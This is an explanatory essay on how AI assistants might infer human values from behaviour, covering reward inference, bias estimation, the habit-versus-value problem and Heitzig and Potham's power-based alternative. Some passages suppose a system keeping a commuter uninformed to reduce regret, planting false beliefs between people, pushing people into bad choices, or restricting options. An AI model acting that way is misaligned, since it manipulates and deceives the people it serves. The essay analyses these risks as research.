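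Supervised Reward Inference, Schwarzer and colleagues' planner-free method, matched or beat the older method for every kind of simulated person on Shah and colleagues' own benchmark. It also works when the behaviour is not an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object was supposed to go, without picking anything up. A second arm trained on the reward inferred from this behaviour covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

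The method learned well from consistent mistakes, such as those of an arm that always reached for the wrong place, provided the true goal could be worked out from the wrong one. Chan and colleagues' observer similarly learned from errors it understood. But the method needs a lot of labelled data, of a kind nobody has for commuters. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. On the easier of two tasks, cutting this to 80 tasks and 100 labels each reduced performance from 0.93 to 0.50, where 1 means reaching the goal. When the labels missed some of the situations the trained arm later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had loopholes there.

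Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, solve the opposite problem. They assume that the reward is known and infer what a person tends to overlook. In their model, a driver first picks a set *C* of objects to pay attention to, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

and then plans as if nothing else were there. *V(C)* is how well that plan works in the real world, |C| is the number of objects in the set, and *H(C)* is the driver's bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object, such as ice.

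They simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids and estimated their biases about ice and traffic cones well. The bias about parked cars was harder to estimate, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers attended to parked cars whatever their bias. In more realistic scenes from recorded traffic, 80 simulated trips, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to estimate three biases. They inferred biases only for simulated drivers, so the method has yet to be tested on people.

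Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who overlooked ice. They supplied the true reward function and let the method add a liking for ice, adjust the noise and change the discount factor, but it still fitted badly. The predicted driver was much more erratic than the real one, and mostly avoided one of two ice patches that the real driver crossed equally often. An observer can at least tell from a bad fit that something is wrong, but could not tell this from the softmax model of the habitual commuter.

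A person may also behave oddly because they are still finding out what they like. Someone new to a city might try every route to work before settling on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing the rewards. They prove results for two kinds of learner and report no experiments.

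The first kind of person is assumed only to improve, so that their average loss from not choosing the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can do nearly as well as this person by predicting that whatever they did last is best. But the observer can't learn how much the person values the other options. Someone who always cycles may care only about cycling, or may be indifferent between all three options.

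The second kind makes softmax choices based on estimates that gradually approach the true values. If the observer knows β, they can recover all the values, up to a constant, from the logarithms of how often the person takes each action. Early mistakes matter less as the record grows. Neither result covers the habitual commuter, who doesn't meet the first assumption because their average loss of 0.2 a morning compared with always cycling never shrinks, or the second because their choices don't approach softmax choice.

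*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a far more general learned model of human behaviour. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment, and also did well on some tasks unlike those it had trained on.

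Critics doubted that this made it a model of the mind. Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. Liu and Ding gave it misleading instructions and found that it often still predicted what people had done under the original ones. This suggests that some of its success comes from patterns in the choice records rather than from understanding what the participants were trying to do.

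Even a perfect version of Centaur would only predict behaviour. It has no separate reward function that an assistant could extract and optimise. In many of its training experiments, participants were told what earns points, so the model never had to infer what they wanted.

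## Whether habits and norm-following are mistakes or values

Suppose the observer has modelled the commuter correctly, including the driving habit and some pressure from colleagues. The model predicts every choice as well as any model could, but an assistant still has to decide what to do tomorrow morning. It could treat the habit and the pressure as interference and get the bicycle ready, or treat them as part of how this person wants to live and warm up the car. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that facts never settle what ought to be without a further assumption.

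A harder case is a woman who promised an elderly uncle years ago that she would phone him every Sunday evening, and who now does it without thinking. If she compared her options each week, she would often choose to watch a film instead. The combined human policy represents her much like the commuter, because both have a strong habit of doing something other than the action with the highest Q-value. Yet most people would want an assistant to help the commuter change, and would object to one that helped her stop phoning.

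### Serving the deliberate self

Peysakhovich's model of the dieter assumes that system 2's reward function is what the person really wants. For the combined human policy, this means serving Q and ignoring the habit policy, the bias terms and the social pressure. The best argument for this assumption is that a habit can outlast every reason the person had for it. A commuter who started driving because of a broken ankle may still be driving ten years later.

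This standard gives a sensible answer for the commuter, but in the niece's case the assistant would suggest a film. A defender could reply that she values keeping her word, so phoning is worth more to her than she judges when she compares the two options on a Sunday evening. That is probably true, but it changes the standard from what she would choose when she deliberates to what she would choose if she deliberated well.

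People's deliberate judgements also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. An assistant that serves the deliberate self would have to choose between the self before the argument and the self after it.

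### Serving the habits and norms people endorse

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that a reward function adequately represents what people value. It stresses that people have limited mental resources, that some values can't be measured on a common scale, and that people construct their preferences. If so, removing the commuter's habits and norms may not reveal truer preferences, and could instead produce preferences that no real person has.

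Habits can also carry out a person's considered choices, as most everyday habits in Rebar and colleagues' study apparently did. The niece may have formed her habit on purpose because she knew she would find an excuse not to ring when she was tired. Her habit would then be a better guide to her values than her reasoning on a particular Sunday. Most people in Gächter and colleagues' experiments obeyed a costly rule when nobody was watching, so an assistant that treated all norm-following as a response to pressure might discount something they believed in.

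This view protects the phone call. For the commuter, the answer depends on whether they endorse driving, but their habit or their coworkers may have produced that endorsement. Najar and colleagues found signs that people value an option more after seeing others choose it. After ten years in an office full of drivers, the commuter may sincerely say that driving suits them. If sincere endorsement were enough, any influence that succeeded in producing it would count as legitimate.

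### Armstrong's normative assumptions

Stuart Armstrong says that someone has to draw the line explicitly, using the normative assumptions that he and Mindermann called for. *Normative assumptions* gives an example that almost everyone already accepts: anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, is a bias rather than a human value. A follow-up post with the same title defines a normative assumption as one that can distinguish between two pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy.

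*Preferences and biases, the information argument* explains why observation can't do this. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's complete policy. For example, the five accounts of the commuter all fit the same travel frequencies. If they were equally plausible beforehand, picking the right one would take log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information that the frequencies don't contain. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) also argues that observation alone cannot resolve some biases. It calls for "prescriptive" alignment, which starts from a view of what an AI system ought to do.

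An assistant could assume that people's stated regrets are accurate. It could then class the commuter's driving as a mistake if they say most evenings that they should have cycled, and leave the niece's phoning habit alone if she never regrets it. But she might grumble every Sunday about losing her evening and still be horrified at the idea of stopping. *Normative assumptions* makes the same point about someone who expresses regret after the gift of an iPhone. Whether the regret reflects their reward function depends on the context in a complicated way. The assistant would need a complicated theory of context to interpret the regret, so it would still have to separate biases from values.

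A system that relied only on regret might also try to minimise it, perhaps by keeping the commuter from finding out how pleasant the cycle path was. Armstrong suggests asking people about their regret, for instance whether they really meant it. Their answers would help, though he notes that people lie, mislead and leave things out.

The first two positions are themselves normative assumptions, so Armstrong's approach mainly requires their supporters to state them openly rather than competing with them. That makes it the most defensible of the three, but it leaves open which assumptions to adopt. One assumption that handles both cases is that a habit expresses a person's values if they would keep it after learning about its origin and drawbacks. The commuter would probably give up driving, and the niece would keep phoning. The result of this test still depends on who explains the drawbacks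 and how, as Slovic and Tversky's participants showed.

### Counting attainable goals instead of inferring one

Heitzig and Potham try to avoid the dispute. They argue that people's goals change and that behaviour doesn't identify them, so their AI system forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. It uses the human policy to answer a different question: if this person wanted *g*, how likely would they be to get it? Let C(g) be that probability, discounted for delay. The system computes it for every goal the person might have and adds up the results:

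X = Σ C(g)^ζ

The person's power is log₂ X, measured in bits. Someone who can reach any one of *k* goals with certainty has X = k, so X is an effective number of attainable goals. The system acts to increase people's power, giving priority to those with the least. For the commuter, it might charge the electric bicycle, check the bus times and keep the car working, without favouring any of the three.

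The parameter ζ measures the preference for reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2. A choice between two coin tosses makes four different goals reachable, each with 50% probability, so X = 4 × (1/2)^ζ. The two situations are equally good at ζ = 1, but at ζ = 2 the coin tosses give X = 1.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive ζ > 1 from a list of axioms. One axiom is that power increases when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This axiom is also a value judgement. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of reaching one goal and a 70% chance of reaching another. At ζ = 2, changing these chances to 20% and 80% raises X from 0.58 to 0.68, even if the person mainly wants the first goal and so is worse off.

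They suggest ζ = 2 mainly for its symmetry. A person who can choose any of *k* outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If the outcome is instead completely random whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) · log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can be useful without inferring a goal, at least when the obstacle blocks many goals.

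### How many options to offer

More options help only if the person can choose well among them. Suppose the system can offer a menu of *k* options, each of which leads with certainty to a different goal. The option the person wants is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. With softmax choice and no habits, the person picks the right option with probability

p = exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1)

This is the same for every goal, so X = k · p^ζ. Taking logarithms gives

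log X = log k + ζβ − ζ · log(exp(β) + k − 1)

To find the best menu, treat *k* as continuous and set the derivative to zero:

1/k − ζ / (exp(β) + k − 1) = 0

Then exp(β) + k − 1 = ζk, and so

k = (exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2 this is 19.1, so the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Effective number of goals, X | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
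| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 4.8 | 2.25 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 5.3 | 2.40 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 4.6 | 2.21 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 1.51 |

At ζ = 1 no menu size is best, because X keeps growing as the menu gets longer. Heitzig and Potham contrast their system with one that maximises information-theoretic empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions can transmit to future states. The latter would offer as many options as it could.

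The best menu by this measure is still surprisingly long, at 19 dishes, and a diner would end up with the wrong dish 47% of the time. A menu of ten has almost as much power and a success rate of 69%. Unless β is small, the success rate at the best menu size is close to 1 − 1/ζ, so a designer who wanted people to succeed about 80% of the time would need a ζ of about 5, which would give a menu of five options.

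The system can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ = 0.99, asking once raises the discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because people also make mistakes when confirming and the extra steps take time.

### The incentive to help people choose better

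In Heitzig and Potham's model, β can depend on the situation. With 19 options, raising β from 3 to 4 increases the chance of a correct choice from 0.53 to 0.75 and doubles X. This gives the system an incentive to seek situations where people choose better. It might ask the commuter about the next day's journey in the evening, when they have time to think, instead of at the front door when they are late. By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann describe it as a sign of manipulation when an AI system pushes people into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function.

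The incentive can also lead the system to restrict people. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person otherwise has an effective 100 goals and the system's discount factor is 0.99, the system will provide the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to withholding such a pill, but the same kind of calculation applies to motorbikes and alcohol, and its result depends on the system's estimate of how rational the person is.

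The measure is also biased against habits. Suppose the commuter's three possible goals are to arrive by bicycle, by bus or by car. With β = 3 and no habits, X is 2.5. The driving habit lowers it to 1.5, because the commuter will often drive even when they want to cycle or take the bus. The system therefore has a reason to weaken the habit even if the commuter wants to drive.

By this measure, the niece's reliable habit looks even worse. If her possible goals are to phone and not to phone, X is 1.8 without a habit. If she phones out of habit 90% of the time, X falls to 1.0, the same as for someone with only one option.

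The system may protect the habit because of its effect on the uncle's power. The system treats her two goals as equally likely, so it expects her to phone half the time without the habit and 95% of the time with it. Suppose the uncle has two possible goals that both depend on the call, such as getting advice or hearing family news. If we ignore his own mistakes, the habit raises his X from 0.5 to 1.8. With the settings in the 2025 paper, the system tries to reduce the sum of 1/X over everyone, and the habit lowers that sum from 2.6 to 1.6. The system would then protect the habit, but only because someone benefits from it, so it would not protect a promise to visit a dead friend's grave in the same way.

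### What the human model still has to get right

Heitzig and Potham's system doesn't require information about the person's goal, but it does require a model of what the person would do for every goal they might have. Armstrong and Mindermann call this mapping from goals to behaviour a planner, and their theorem applies to planners as well as to reward functions. Researchers can study planners by assigning people goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did. This is much harder with a goal such as breaking a promise to an uncle, because people may not act as they would if they really had that goal.

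Heitzig and Potham want the system to rely mostly on the structure of the world, such as which actions are available and where they lead. But they acknowledge that the habit weight, the habit policy and people's beliefs about one another are "semantically loaded", meaning that setting them requires an understanding of what behaviour means. For example, the Sunday call reduces the niece's power if the modeller classes it as a habit, but not if they class it as the deliberate pursuit of a goal. The modeller therefore still faces the dispute about error and value. Listing the goals takes judgement too, since treating trips by red bus and by blue bus as separate goals would count bus travel twice.

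Norms raise a further problem because they partly consist of expectations about other people, which the system may be able to change. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each give way or push ahead. If both give way, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one gives way, that person's chance is 33% and the other's is 100%. If neither does, each has a 17% chance. Someone who expects the other to push ahead does best by giving way. The system can therefore get the 75% outcome for both by making each wrongly believe that the other will push ahead. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between people's beliefs about one another and its own predictions.

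They also warn that faults in training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate human model and lead to "wishful thinking". The system's score is higher if people choose well, so a model that exaggerates β makes the system's plans look better than they are. Suppose a person's β is 1 but the system estimates it at 3. It offers 19 options, and the person gets what they want 13% of the time instead of the predicted 53%. Two options would be best for this person. If the system instead underestimates β and offers only two options to someone whose β is 3, X is 1.8 instead of 5.3. Either error reduces X by a factor of about three, so Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side doesn't clearly apply here.

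Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a person's power in this sense sets a minimum on how much their behaviour reveals about their goal. This minimum rises with power, but the amount actually revealed may not. The result holds for the modelled person, and for the real person only as far as the model is accurate. They also show that a person's behaviour reveals nothing about their goal if they would act the same way whatever they wanted. For example, if a commuter always drives out of habit, the system could never learn from watching them that it was failing to help.

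Heitzig and Potham propose a middle ground in which the system starts with no view about people's goals and gradually learns which are more likely. It would then give more weight to the goals the commuter seems to have, which should make it more useful. But to learn those goals from a morning of driving, it would again have to decide how much of the driving was habit.
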